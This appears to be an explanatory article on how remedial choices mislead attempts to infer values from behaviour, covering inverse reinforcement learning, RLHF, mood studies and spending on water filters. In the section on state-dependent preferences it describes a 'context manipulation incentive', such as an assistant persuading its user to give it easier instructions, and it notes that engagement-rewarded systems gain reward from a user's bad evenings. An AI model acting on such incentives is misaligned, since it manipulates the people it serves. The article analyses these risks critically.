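# Reverse causation in inferring human values from observed choices

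## How circumstances shape choices and mislead an observer

Economists, companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often infer people's values from their choices. Choices leave records, which are easier to gather than considered opinions. The inference becomes risky when a choice results from the person's circumstance, meaning the condition they are in when they choose. For example, people take painkillers because they are in pain, and hire help with dressing because illness has made dressing hard. People make remedial choices like these to relieve or offset a bad circumstance, and would not make them without it.

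An observer who sees only records of painkiller purchases might conclude that the buyers like pills. If the observer also learns that the buyers are in more pain than other people, the pills may even seem to cause pain. Blaming the pills is a case of reverse causation, in which an outcome, or the condition behind it, produces the choice, but the observer assumes that the choice produces the outcome or aims at it.

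### Reading values from choices

Economists call a preference that an observer infers from someone's choices a revealed preference. If a shopper takes apples when they could have had pears for the same money, the observer infers that they prefer apples. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The proposal was influential, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, economists have largely not followed it, and the dominant view today is that a preference is a ranking in someone's mind. On that view, a choice is only evidence of the ranking, and other things can cause the same choice.

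Computer scientists work with a numerical version of this problem. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour. Skalse and Abate relate IRL to revealed preference in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), noting that IRL deals with long sequences of decisions, while work on preferences usually deals with single ones.

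Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, set out the procedure. The analyst lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the person, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Any candidate reward function *R* then implies a best course of action. The analyst asks how probable the recorded actions would be if the person followed that course with occasional random slips, and updates by Bayes' rule:

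P(*R* given the record) ∝ P(*R*) × the product of P(action given state, *R*) over all recorded steps.

Candidate values gain credence when they make the recorded choices probable. The state is supposed to contain everything that affects the decision, including a headache or a lonely week, but in practice it contains only what somebody logged.

Designers usually train recommender systems, the programs that pick the next item on a video or news site, to show what a user is likely to engage with. They measure engagement by recorded use, such as clicks, watch time, messages and return visits. Chatbot developers train a reward model on human comparisons or ratings to predict which output people prefer, then use its predictions to train the chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

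All these methods assume that people value what they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces this assumption from rational choice theory into IRL, RLHF and recommender research. It seems very common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 82% treat preferences as a stand-in for values, while 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. The sampling favors this result, because the reviewers chose highly cited papers that cite four founding works on training models from human feedback, but that literature underlies the most widely used methods.

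### When the record leaves out the circumstance

The function *u(a, s)* gives the value of option *a* to a person in circumstance *s*. A painkiller has a high value when *s* is pain and little or none otherwise. A state-dependent preference is a ranking of options that holds only in a given circumstance.

Suppose someone is in pain one day in ten. On that day a painkiller is worth 20 to her and a sweet is worth 1. On the other nine days the painkiller is worth 0 and the sweet is still worth 1. If she can choose one of them each day, she takes the painkiller once and the sweet nine times. An observer who records her choice *a* but not her state *s* has to represent *u(a, s)* with a single *u(a)*, and no single ranking is right on all ten days. Ranking by counts puts the sweet first, but averaging the true values over the ten days puts the painkiller first, at 2 to the sweet's 1. The counts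 don't show that she prefers the painkiller only on pain days, or how strongly she prefers it then.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this for the way developers fit reward models. They write utility as *u(a, z)*, where *z* is "hidden context", anything that affects a person's answer and is missing from the model's input. The usual fitting method assumes that people choose between two options with probability

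P(*a* over *b*) = e^*u(a)* / (e^*u(a)* + e^*u(b)*),

so that a clear favourite wins nearly always and a near-tie is close to a coin toss. When *z* is hidden, the fitted utility ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. A rule of that kind registers how often an option wins and ignores by how much. In the paper's own illustration, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students that users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. It then offers less of that information to the few who badly need it. There the hidden context is who is answering, but the algebra is the same for one person on different days. The proof also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more records of the same kind would not help.

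### Four ways to misread a choice

Reverse causation is easy to confuse with three other faults, and painkillers can illustrate them all. Suppose a researcher asks people one evening whether they took a painkiller and how much pain they are in. Those who took one report more pain. They took the painkiller because they were in pain, so an observer who concludes that the painkiller caused the pain has reversed cause and effect.

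Confounding requires a separate factor, a confounder, that influences both the choice and the outcome. Flu makes people take painkillers and also keeps them off work, so painkiller use and absences are correlated even if neither affects the other. Whether a case counts as confounding or reverse causation can depend on how often the observer measures. The survey result is reverse causation if there is one pain score for the whole evening. If pain is scored once before the pill and again after it, the earlier pain becomes a confounder, because it influences both the pill-taking and the later pain. The observer can then compare people who started the evening in equal pain.

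Sometimes a person has little to choose from. If the only open pharmacy stocks a single brand, a customer's purchase is no evidence of which brand she prefers. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer who wrongly believes a person could have done something may infer that she places a high value on not doing it. Other people's choices can also limit a person's options, as when everyone she knows uses the same messaging service.

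Error and temptation can also lead people to choose something other than what they want. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. She may falsely believe it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. In their longer example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They ran IRL on her behaviour with two models of how she decides. With a model in which Alice is rational apart from random slips, IRL assigned a very high probability after six days to her not caring about the paper. With a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate unpleasantness too much weight, it never assigned that a high probability. Researchers call the fault in the simpler model misspecification, a wrong assumption about how preferences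 turn into behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that IRL assumes a person is already close to optimal, when people are often still learning.

These cases are worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. In Alice's case, the observer needs a better model of her decision-making. In the pharmacy case, the observer needs a list of what was in stock. Neither would help in the flu case, where the observer has to find out who was ill. A remedial choice, such as taking a pill for a headache, can be a perfectly good decision, with the only mistake being the observer's interpretation of it.

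### A comforting show

An invented example illustrates how large the distortion can be. A person has 30 bad evenings out of 100, and she tends to watch a comforting show on the bad ones. Without the show, her mood is 3 on a bad evening and 7 on a good one, and watching it always adds 1.

| | Evenings | With the show | Mood with it | Mood without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 30 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
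| Good | 70 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

On the 31 evenings with the show, mean mood is (24 × 4 + 7 × 8) / 31, or 4.9. On the 69 evenings without it, mean mood is (6 × 3 + 63 × 7) / 69, or 6.65. The show helps every time, but comparing these means makes it appear to lower mood by 1.75.

The gap arises because she watched the show mostly on bad evenings. Of the 31 evenings with the show, 24 were bad, compared with 6 of the other 69. Without the show, her mood on those 31 evenings would have averaged 3.9, which is 2.75 points below the average for the other 69. The show made up 1 of those points. An observer who knows which evenings were bad can recover the true effect by comparing bad evenings with and without the show (4 against 3) and doing the same for the rest (8 against 7).

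Random assignment reveals the show's real effect without that knowledge. If a fair coin toss decides which evenings have the show, bad evenings fall into both groups in about the same proportion, because the toss doesn't depend on how the day went. The averages then come to about 6.8 with the show and 5.8 without it, and the difference is the show's effect. When random assignment isn't possible, economists look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the outcome only by shifting the choice.

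Suppose her life gets worse and her bad evenings rise from 30 to 60. She still watches on eight in ten bad evenings and one in ten good ones, so her viewing rises from 31 evenings to 52, while her mean mood falls from 6.11 to 5.12. Each good evening that turns bad adds 0.7 evenings to her expected viewing and lowers that evening's mood by 3.3 points. A system rewarded for viewing receives more reward after this change, whether or not it helped cause it.

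The show now adds 52 mood points over the 100 evenings, up from 31. The viewing count therefore accurately reflects how much relief the show gave her, but it doesn't measure how much relief she needed.

The pooled counts also mislead an observer who wants to learn her tastes, which did not change between the two periods. Fitting the choice formula to these counts gives a value of watching, relative to not watching, of ln(31/69), or −0.80, in the first period and ln(52/48), or +0.08, in the second, as if she had gone from disliking the show to mildly liking it. Fitting the formula separately by type of evening gives +1.39 on bad evenings and −2.20 on good ones in both periods.

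### Do such choices express a preference?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the 24 shows on bad evenings. One view is that they express a legitimate, state-dependent preference, and that the observer's only mistake was to leave out *s*. This view predicts the stable figures of +1.39 and −2.20. Economists have long reasoned this way about health, without treating a sick person's wish for prepared meals as suspect. Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, in *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function*, observe that illness can raise the value of some spending, because prepared meals or help with self-care partly substitute for good health. If so, the best level of health insurance benefits is higher than a model without state dependence would imply.

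Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a test for which conditions belong in *s*. They separate conditions of experience from conditions of choosing by asking what would remain if a planner made the decision on the person's behalf. Hunger would remain, so it belongs in the description of what the person gets, and the object of choice becomes a plan such as "eat if hungry". The moment of choosing and the way the options are presented apply to whoever is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel call these ancillary conditions, meaning features that may affect behaviour but that a planner would not count in judging how well off the person is.

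The classification matters because their welfare criterion is cautious. Roughly, it ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Suppose a person always takes a pill when she is in pain and never otherwise. If pain is an ancillary condition, her choices conflict and the criterion cannot rank taking the pill against not taking it. The conflict disappears if pain is part of what she experiences. Pain, hunger and loneliness all pass the test easily, which favours the state-dependent reading for most remedial choices.

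The advice for system builders is then to record the circumstance, learn a separate value for each option within it, and act on the value that fits the current circumstance. Often, though, the system cannot observe the circumstance. In a short comment on a cooperative form of IRL, Meaning Labs describes a person who makes coffee to please a boss. A robot that cannot observe the office politics learns that its owner wants coffee made. As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of possible values for each option instead of one number. In their experiments, a wide spread flagged places where hidden context affected the choices. This is a useful warning, but it does not identify the missing circumstance.

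Even when *s* is fully recorded, the choices are between options within a circumstance. Our viewer was never offered a choice between a good evening without the show and a bad evening with it. Adding any amount *k(s)* to the value of every option in circumstance *s* doesn't change the behaviour the choice formula predicts, because *k(s)* cancels. The record therefore can't show how good or bad each circumstance is in itself, unless the person also makes choices that change *s*, such as taking trouble to avoid bad evenings. If a builder sets the value of not watching at zero on every evening, the show scores +1.39 on bad evenings and −2.20 on good ones. A machine that adds up such scores over a year then gets its highest total from a year of bad evenings.

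Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If a system's reward *R(s, c)* depends on the state *s* and the context *c*, and the system sums that reward across contexts, it has a reason to enter and stay in whichever contexts give more reward. They call this a context manipulation incentive. Their example is an assistant that persuades its user to give it easier instructions. They accept context-sensitive rewards for systems whose scope is narrow enough. The state-dependent method is therefore sound for picking an option on a given evening, but it needs to be supplemented once the system can influence what kind of evening it will be.

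A different view holds that a choice made under pressure is weak evidence of what someone values, however well the observer describes the pressure. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that revealed preferences mix values with impulse, addiction, social pressure and passing fads. The data look the same whether a person puts career before relationships out of ambition or because other people expect it. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, so it is a poor guide to their preferences in emergencies. He also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have lived with deprivation may adapt by wanting less, because they have stopped expecting more.

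Adaptation is a problem for the state-dependent view. A system that recorded *s* as "lifelong poverty" and learned *u(a, s)* accurately would give poor people little because they ask for little. The headache, by contrast, is a large part of why the choice to take a painkiller is informative, and it does not distort that choice. An observer who discarded every choice made in pain would lose the best evidence about painkillers.

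A builder who takes this view has to decide which choices to discount. Some economists do this by "pruning", or excluding certain choices from those they use to judge welfare. Bernheim and Rangel allow for pruning but show why the data cannot settle which choices to exclude. Suppose a person picks one option in the heat of the moment and the other a day ahead. One analyst trusts the choice made ahead of time, while another argues that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. The person's choices are consistent with both interpretations. Edelman and colleagues extend the objection to all such fixes, since deciding which conditions distort choices already requires a view about what is good for people. They seem right, but the objection is less damaging than they suggest, because a builder can write the judgement down, for instance that purchases made during a gambling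 binge should be ignored, and let others dispute it. A builder can also give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought, an approach Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour when a system does have to infer preferences.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system of broad scope. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that people construct preferences by weighing reasons and values afresh in each situation, so their preferences shift with context, adapt to what is available and depend on other people. When a person's preferences conflict across situations, some further standard has to determine which of them a system should serve, and the paper proposes aiming at that standard directly. Under this proposal, a system with a narrow job should meet the norms of that job. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which does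 not assume it knows what a person wants, carry conclusions from one context into another without warrant, or manipulate people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that RLHF already works somewhat like this, because raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless and seldom report what they would want for themselves.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction with a system partly creates the preferences it is supposed to satisfy, so satisfying them cannot show whether the system respected people or shaped them. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, rejects aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, arguing that even coherent preferences frequently drive societies towards dysfunction. Remedial choices do not support so broad a claim, since the problem in the example of the comforting show was not that the viewer wanted something bad.

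A builder persuaded by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop counting views as success. The builder would first describe what a good recommender does for someone having a bad evening, which might well include offering the show, and then test the system against that description. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider the older method of learning a reward function acceptable where the task is narrow and people readily trade one consideration against another, as in buying groceries or planning a trip.

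The obvious worry is who sets the standards. Bernheim and Rangel note that many economists hesitate to adopt a standard of welfare that is not based on choice, because the alternative tends towards paternalism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the standards, and that a good assistant leaves hard choices to the person. How that negotiation would work for a product with a billion users is an open question. Edelman and colleagues, who want richer models of value for similar reasons, describe their own approach as still mostly theoretical. Changing the target also does not solve the inference problem. An assistant that meets every norm of good assistance still has to learn what its user likes, largely from what she does, and it will misread her if it cannot tell whether she is having a bad evening or a good one.

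## Low mood and what people do next

Mood can change within hours, and few records of behaviour include it. An observer also can't assume that low mood skews a record in a particular direction. In one line of research, people in a low mood went on to do things that cheered them up, while in another they went on to read gloomier web pages, which made them feel worse.

### Walks after bad mornings

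In *Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities* (2016), Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues analysed reports from more than 28,000 people who used 58 seconds, a free French-language phone app, for an average of 27 days. The app prompted them at random moments, four times a day by default. Each time, they rated their mood from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy), then chose what they were doing from a list of 25 activities.

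Taquet and colleagues wanted to know why people wash the dishes if they try to feel as good as they can. Perhaps daily demands determine most of what people do, in which case mood should not predict what they do next. Perhaps people look after their mood only when it is very good or very bad, and do their chores in between. The researchers favoured a third idea, hedonic flexibility, in which people in a low mood seek quick rewards, while a good mood lets them take on dull tasks that bring benefits later.

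To test these ideas they used pairs of reports up to 12 hours apart and fitted an equation for each activity. It predicts the odds of the activity, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

log odds of activity at time 2 = constant + *b* × mood at time 1 + *c* × mood at time 2 + controls.

The controls cover the time of day, the type of day, the person's earlier activities and the gap between reports. The coefficient *b* is meant to show how mood affects the next choice.

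Earlier mood predicted 15 of the 25 activities. When mood was 10 points lower, the odds of later doing sport were 13% higher, of going out into nature 9% higher and of chatting 7% higher. When it was 10 points higher, the odds of later doing housework were 4% higher and of working 5% higher. Mood tended to rise with sport, nature and chatting and to fall with housework and work, as hedonic flexibility predicts.

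Taquet and colleagues use a Sunday afternoon as an example to show the size of the effect. A person whose mood score was 10 that morning has a 4.32% chance of being out in nature, compared with 2.08% for someone who scored 90. The chance of doing housework is 4.43% for the person who scored 10 and 5.64% for the person who scored 90.

Suppose an observer sees only the activities of a person who fits these figures. On unhappy Sundays she walks about as often as she cleans, and on happy ones she cleans almost three times as often. If she has an unhappy spring and a happy summer, she will seem to have lost interest in walking and taken up housework, though her tastes never changed. Ranking by counts also puts housework above walking in both seasons, even though walking is the one that cheers her up. She presumably does the housework to have a clean flat, which a count of hours spent cleaning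 doesn't reveal.

Recording her mood each evening might not help. Suppose her mood starts at 10 on half her Sundays and at 90 on the other half, and half of that difference lasts until evening. Suppose also that a walk adds 6 points and housework takes off 2. Two-thirds of her walks follow unhappy mornings, so her evening mood averages 1.2 points lower on Sundays with a walk than on Sundays without one. It averages 0.5 points higher on Sundays with housework than on Sundays without it. The observer would get both effects backwards, because she walks more on bad days, as with the comforting show, and does more housework on good days.

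### The problem with later mood

These examples take the published figures at face value, but the term *c* is a reason to doubt them. Taquet and colleagues included later mood so that the link between earlier mood and activity would not merely run through it. However, the activity itself affects later mood.

In effect, the Sunday comparison is between an unhappy person and a happy person who report the same mood in the afternoon. Someone whose mood has risen from 10 to 50 has probably been doing something pleasant, and someone whose mood has fallen from 90 to 50 may well have been doing a chore. Walks would therefore seem to follow bad mornings even if nobody considered their mood when choosing what to do.

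A little algebra shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose people choose activities without regard to mood. Later mood equals a constant, plus ρ times earlier mood, plus δ if the person does the activity, plus random variation with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule then gives

log odds of activity, given both moods = constant + (δ/σ²) × (later mood − ρ × earlier mood).

The coefficient on earlier mood is −ρδ/σ². It is negative for anything that raises mood and positive for anything that lowers it, which is the hedonic flexibility pattern. With ρ = 0.5, σ = 15 and the effects assumed above, a mood 10 points lower appears to raise the odds of a walk by 14%, and a mood 10 points higher appears to raise the odds of housework by almost 5%. The published figures are 9% and 4%.

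The inputs are invented, so this shows only that the published pattern could arise without any effect of mood on choice. The checks in the paper don't exclude that possibility. To rule out a fixed daily sequence of activities, Taquet and colleagues compared equations with and without earlier mood, but both versions contained later mood. They also found the same pattern in ten random parts of the sample, which would happen under either explanation.

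A dispute over a follow-up study suggests that the problem is real. *Happiness and Social Behavior* (Quoidbach et al., 2019) tracked more than 30,000 people for a month and reported that they sought pleasant company when they felt bad and put up with solitude when they felt good, a pattern called hedonic flexibility. *In which direction does happiness predict subsequent social interactions?* (Elmer, 2021) reanalysed the public data with alternative models and concluded that one of the main findings was not robust. People who are 10 points happier have about 3% higher odds of being alone at the next report if the model includes later happiness, but about 5% lower odds if it doesn't.

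Later happiness arguably belongs in the model because it partly reflects how happy someone is in general, and generally happy people have more company. Without it, that long-run difference could hide a brief effect of mood. A World Health Organization survey in six countries offers a better test, because people described the previous day episode by episode, with no gaps. Unhappier people were slightly more likely to have company in the next episode, even without adjustment for later happiness, and the link weakened over subsequent episodes. This supports a short-lived tendency to seek company when low, although people who reconstruct a day from memory already know how it turned out. The figures for sport and housework remain doubtful.

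Repeated sampling has other limits. It can show that Sunday afternoon's housework did not cause a low mood that morning, but the person may have been gloomy because she knew the housework was coming. The equation also has no term for the individual, so it mixes changes within one person's life with differences between people. An unemployed person, for example, may be unhappier than average and is less often at work, whatever her mood that morning.

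The users, whose average age was 28, were volunteers who had downloaded a well-being app after French media coverage. They could reject prompts, and may have done so most often when they felt miserable. Taquet and colleagues call for experiments, such as sending cheering or upsetting material to people's phones and recording what they do next.

A much smaller study, Pichardo and Mausbach's *Relations between mood and daily activities* (2023), followed 50 informal caregivers for 14 days. Their mood one day didn't predict how many activities they did the next day or how much they enjoyed them, but their enjoyment one day did predict their mood the next. Daily ratings could easily miss an effect that lasts an hour or two, so this result is only weak evidence against hedonic flexibility.

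### Gloomier pages after low moods

In *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, Kelly and Sharot (2024) ran four studies of what people read online, with 1,145 participants. They scored each page's negativity as the share of its words that a published list rates as very negative, such as "despise" and "danger", and scored positive words separately. The negative score agreed fairly well with human ratings of the same pages, but it ignores context, so a report of falling cancer deaths could count as negative.

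In the first study, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days, and in the second, 447 people browsed once for 30 minutes. Both groups then submitted their browsing histories. Participants with more symptoms of poor mental health read slightly more negative pages, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.14.

Many participants also rated their mood before and after browsing. Those who started in a lower mood read more negative pages, and those who read more negative pages felt worse afterwards, even after adjusting for starting mood. The link between starting mood and negative pages was weak: starting mood explained about 1% of the variation in how negative the pages were in the second study, and the result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance in both studies. Positive words showed no consistent link with mood.

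A confounder could explain the link between low mood and negative reading. Someone whose father has just gone into hospital is likely to feel low and to look up his illness. Kelly and Sharot therefore ran a third study, with 102 people, and chose the first pages for them. Each participant read two of six very negative pages or two of six neutral ones, rated their mood again, and then browsed freely for ten minutes. The negative group reported a clearly worse mood. Very negative words made up 3.4% of the text on the pages this group browsed freely, compared with 2.6% for the neutral group.

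### Which claims rest on experiments

The claim that negative pages lower mood has the best support because the researchers decided what people read, but they did not actively randomise participants. They recruited the two groups within 35 minutes of each other, using identical advertisements, and nobody knew there were two conditions. Large differences between the groups are therefore unlikely, but this method is weaker than random assignment. Kelly and Sharot also excluded 37 of the 139 people who completed the study because their histories contained too little text. Those people had already read the assigned pages, so excluding them could have made the groups less comparable.

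The evidence that low mood leads to negative reading is weaker. The assigned pages serve as an instrumental variable for mood, but they may also influence later browsing directly. Someone who has just read about a murder trial may look up the verdict out of curiosity, whatever her mood. An experiment that lowered mood with sad music would avoid most of this problem.

No experiment in the paper changed anyone's mental health. The third study measured mood over minutes, and the first two measured symptoms only once. Yet Sharot told MIT News, "After browsing this content, their symptoms become worse." She also said that people with symptoms are more likely to go online, although participants in the first two studies were told to browse for a set time.

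A later study, *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026), did follow symptoms over time. It collected 111 million phone screenshots from 145 adults over a year, one every five seconds while the phone was in use. Participants answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety every two weeks, and a computer model rated how pleasant or unpleasant each screenshot was. When someone's screen was more negative than usual for that person, their next depression score tended to be higher. There was no such overall link for anxiety.

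People whose screens were generally more negative than other people's were not more depressed. That differs from the 2024 finding, but the estimate is too imprecise to contradict it. The low mood may also have come first, because the depression questionnaire asks about the preceding days, some of which the screenshots also cover. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause. The study also included only volunteers who had agreed to have everything on their phones recorded.

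### Repairing a mood or matching it

Mood-repairing choices, such as a walk after a bad morning, tend to lift a low mood, while mood-matching choices, such as gloomy reading, share its tone and can prolong it. The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The 58 seconds study listed the internet as a single activity, so the researchers could not see what people read there. The same person might go for a run because she feels low and then spend the evening reading about redundancies.

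One reason for the difference may be that people know a walk will probably cheer them up, but can't easily tell how a search result will make them feel. In their fourth study, Kelly and Sharot gave 109 people search queries with three results each, one positive, one neutral and one negative. About half saw labels indicating whether each page tends to make people feel better or worse, and that group chose fewer negative pages. The evidence is modest, since the result only just reached significance and the researchers again did not actively randomise. But it suggests that people choose some negative pages because they don't know how the pages will make them feel, so an observer would be wrong to treat every click as a preference for negative content.

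Another 200 people all saw labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24%, and felt better after the more positive ones. Without an unlabelled group for comparison, this can't show that the labels improved anyone's mood overall, and people may have felt better partly because the labels led them to expect it.

Choosing information that matches a low mood can also serve a purpose. Kelly and Sharot point out that negative information about smoking and cancer may save a reader's life. A worried smoker who reads it is acting to protect her health, even though it doesn't improve her mood that evening. Kelly and Sharot therefore advise against labelling pages by emotional tone alone, and have built a browser tool that also scores how useful and informative a page is.

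People may also differ in how much they repair their moods. *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression* (Taquet and four colleagues, 2020) uses an index of how strongly people stabilise their mood through their choice of activities. Among the 58 seconds users, the index was 0.96 for people whose mood was generally high and 0.63 for those whose mood was generally low. In the World Health Organization survey, it was 0.68 for people with no history of depression and 0.03 for those with one. The comparison can't show whether weak mood repair leads to depression or depression weakens mood repair. Either way, an observer who assumed that unhappy people choose what cheers them up would be least accurate about people with a history of depression.

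Taking the findings at face value, the table shows what happens when an observer compares people's moods with and without each choice.

| Choice | More common in | Effect on mood | How the comparison misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Low mood | Raises it | Benefit looks too small, or like harm |
| Housework | Good mood | Lowers it | Cost looks too small, or like a benefit |
| Negative pages | Low mood | Lowers it | Harm looks too large |

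People take more walks and read more negative pages when life goes badly, so a log of choices alone is not enough to tell which activity helps. A system that offered a person more of whatever she turned to on bad days would help her if she took walks but make her feel worse if she read negative pages. Kelly and Sharot warn that recommendation algorithms trained on past behaviour could strengthen the loop between low mood and negative reading, a risk for any feed that learns from time spent.

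Even for a single kind of choice, the direction of the link with mood may vary from person to person. In the screenshot study, the average slope linking more pleasant screens to the next depression score was −0.36, but the standard deviation of the slopes across people was 1.74. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about four in ten people have a slope above zero, so their depression scores tend to be higher after more pleasant screens. For those people, a correction based on the average would have the wrong sign.

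## Water filters: inferring the value of clean water from defensive spending

Tap water is easier to study than mood because it changes slowly, whole neighbourhoods share it, and water companies have to measure it. People who dislike their tap water can buy filters, softeners or bottled water, and economists have spent more than four decades working out what these purchases reveal.

Economists call this averting behaviour: costly action that people take to protect themselves from a hazard or nuisance. The money they spend on it is called defensive expenditure. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis (EPA, 2024) give air filters, boiling water and preventive medical care as examples.

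Cleaner tap water and quieter streets have no price because nobody sells them separately. The method is appealing because it infers their value from spending on things that do have a price, such as double glazing, which partly substitutes for quiet. The chapter on the subject in OECD's *Revealed preference methods* explains that if a council calms the traffic, households will spend less on double glazing, and the fall in spending indicates what the quiet is worth to them. The main alternative is to ask people what they would pay, but their answers concern hypothetical money.

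### What a slightly better tap is worth

The usual model treats a household as a small producer that combines purchases with its surroundings to make something it wants. Suppose a household cares about the quality of the water it drinks, *h*, and about its other spending, *x*. Drinking quality depends on the amount of filtering, *f*, and on the quality of the tap water, *q*. Filtering costs *p* per unit, and income *m* covers both kinds of spending:

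utility = *U(x, h)*, with *h* = *h(f, q)* and *x* + *pf* = *m*.

Now the tap water improves slightly. Let *h_q* be the gain in drinking quality from one more unit of tap quality, and *h_f* the gain from one more unit of filtering. For each unit of improvement at the tap, the household can cut its filtering by *h_q*/*h_f* and still drink the same water. It saves

*p* × *h_q*/*h_f*,

which is the price of filtering times the amount of filtering that the improvement replaces.

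This saving is also exactly what the household would pay for the improvement. A household that chooses well buys filtering until the last pound spent on it is worth a pound of other spending, so *U_h* × *h_f* = *p* × *U_x*, where *U_h* and *U_x* are the utility gained from a little more *h* and a little more other spending. The improvement at the tap is worth (*U_h*/*U_x*) × *h_q* in money. Replacing *U_h*/*U_x* with *p*/*h_f* gives the same expression as before, which does not contain the utility function.

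Courant and Porter (1981), in *Averting Expenditure and the Cost of Pollution*, derived this result for soap and dirty air. They point out that an economist could in principle use the technology of cleaning to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air, without knowing their tastes. Tastes still affect how much filtering a household buys, and this affects the estimate if each extra filter does less than the one before.

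Suppose a cartridge costs £6 and raises the quality of a household's drinking water over the year by 5 points on a 100-point scale. The tap water scores 60, and the household buys six cartridges to reach 90. If the tap water improves to 65, the household needs only five, so the improvement is worth £6 a year, or £1.20 a point. A fussier neighbour who wants 95 needs seven cartridges before the improvement and six after it, so the improvement is also worth £6 a year to them.

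### Filter sales as a taste for filters

The first household never liked filters, and would gladly have swapped all six cartridges for a tap that scored 90 and kept the £36. An observer who sees only the sales would wrongly conclude that the household likes filters, and that it liked them less when it went from six cartridges to five.

If the observer also records tap water quality, they could learn a preference for filters that depends on that quality and correctly predict sales for both good and bad water. But the model would still assign the value to the cartridge, not to clean water, so a water company could not use it to estimate what better water is worth.

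People also buy filters and bottled water for several reasons. Lanz and Provins (2016), in *The demand for tap water quality*, surveyed 4,520 households in England and Wales about what they bought and why. About 18% used a filter jug and 16% bought bottled water. Only one in three households gave poor taste, smell or appearance as the main reason for what they did. One in four mentioned the convenience of bottled water, and 12% wanted to reuse the bottles. Counting every bottle as a defence against bad tap water would badly overstate how much people dislike tap water.

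The EPA warns of the same difficulty with other goods. An air conditioner cools a room as well as filtering the air, so its price overstates what the buyer pays for clean air. A bicycle helmet can be uncomfortable, so its price understates what the wearer gives up for safety.

### When buying a softener changes the rating

Many researchers ask households to rate their water and then relate spending to the ratings, because people act on what they believe about it. But the spending may also affect the ratings. Suppose two neighbours have equally hard water, which leaves scale in kettles and washing machines. One spends £100 a year on softening and, being used to soft water at home, rates the supply as medium. The other spends nothing and rates it very hard. A researcher comparing the two might conclude that people who think their water is hard spend less on softening it.

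This is an example of endogeneity, the econometric term for an explanatory variable that is correlated with the unobserved causes of what it is meant to explain. Let *s* be a household's spending, *w* the hardness it perceives and *o* the hardness a laboratory measures:

*s* = γ*w* + ε

*w* = φ*o* − λ*s* + η

The researcher wants γ, the effect of perceived hardness on spending. The term ε covers other reasons to spend, such as owning a new dishwasher, η covers other influences on the rating, and λ measures how far softening lowers the rating. If *o*, ε and η are unrelated to one another, a simple regression of spending on ratings estimates

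γ − λVar(ε) / [(1 + λγ)Var(*w*)].

When λ is positive, the estimate is too small, and surveying more households doesn't correct it. But λ could also be negative, which would make the estimate too large, because people who have used softened water may notice how hard the untreated supply is by comparison.

### Lanz's two stages

Lanz (2015), in *Avertive expenditures, endogenous quality perception, and the demand for public goods*, proposed using measured water quality as an instrumental variable for perceived quality. Lanz and Provins (2016) developed the idea further in *Using averting expenditures to estimate the demand for public goods*.

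The first stage predicts each household's rating from the measured water quality in its area and from characteristics such as income, age and health. The second stage relates spending to the predicted rating. A household's own softener can change its opinion of the water but not the measured hardness of the local supply, so the predicted rating excludes the effect of spending on the rating. Lanz and Provins fit the two stages together, using a tobit model to account for the many households that spend nothing. The model assumes an underlying demand that can fall below zero, in which case recorded spending is zero.

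The method requires that measured quality affect spending only through perceived quality, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. Measured quality must also be unrelated to the other causes of spending. This second condition would fail if, for example, people who care more about water quality moved to areas with good water and also bought more filters.

The condition is plausible for hardness, because local geology determines it, water companies in England and Wales do not soften the supply, and few people would move house over it. But shops in hard-water towns may promote softening tablets more, so residents buy more of them whatever they think of the water. That would make the corrected estimate too high.

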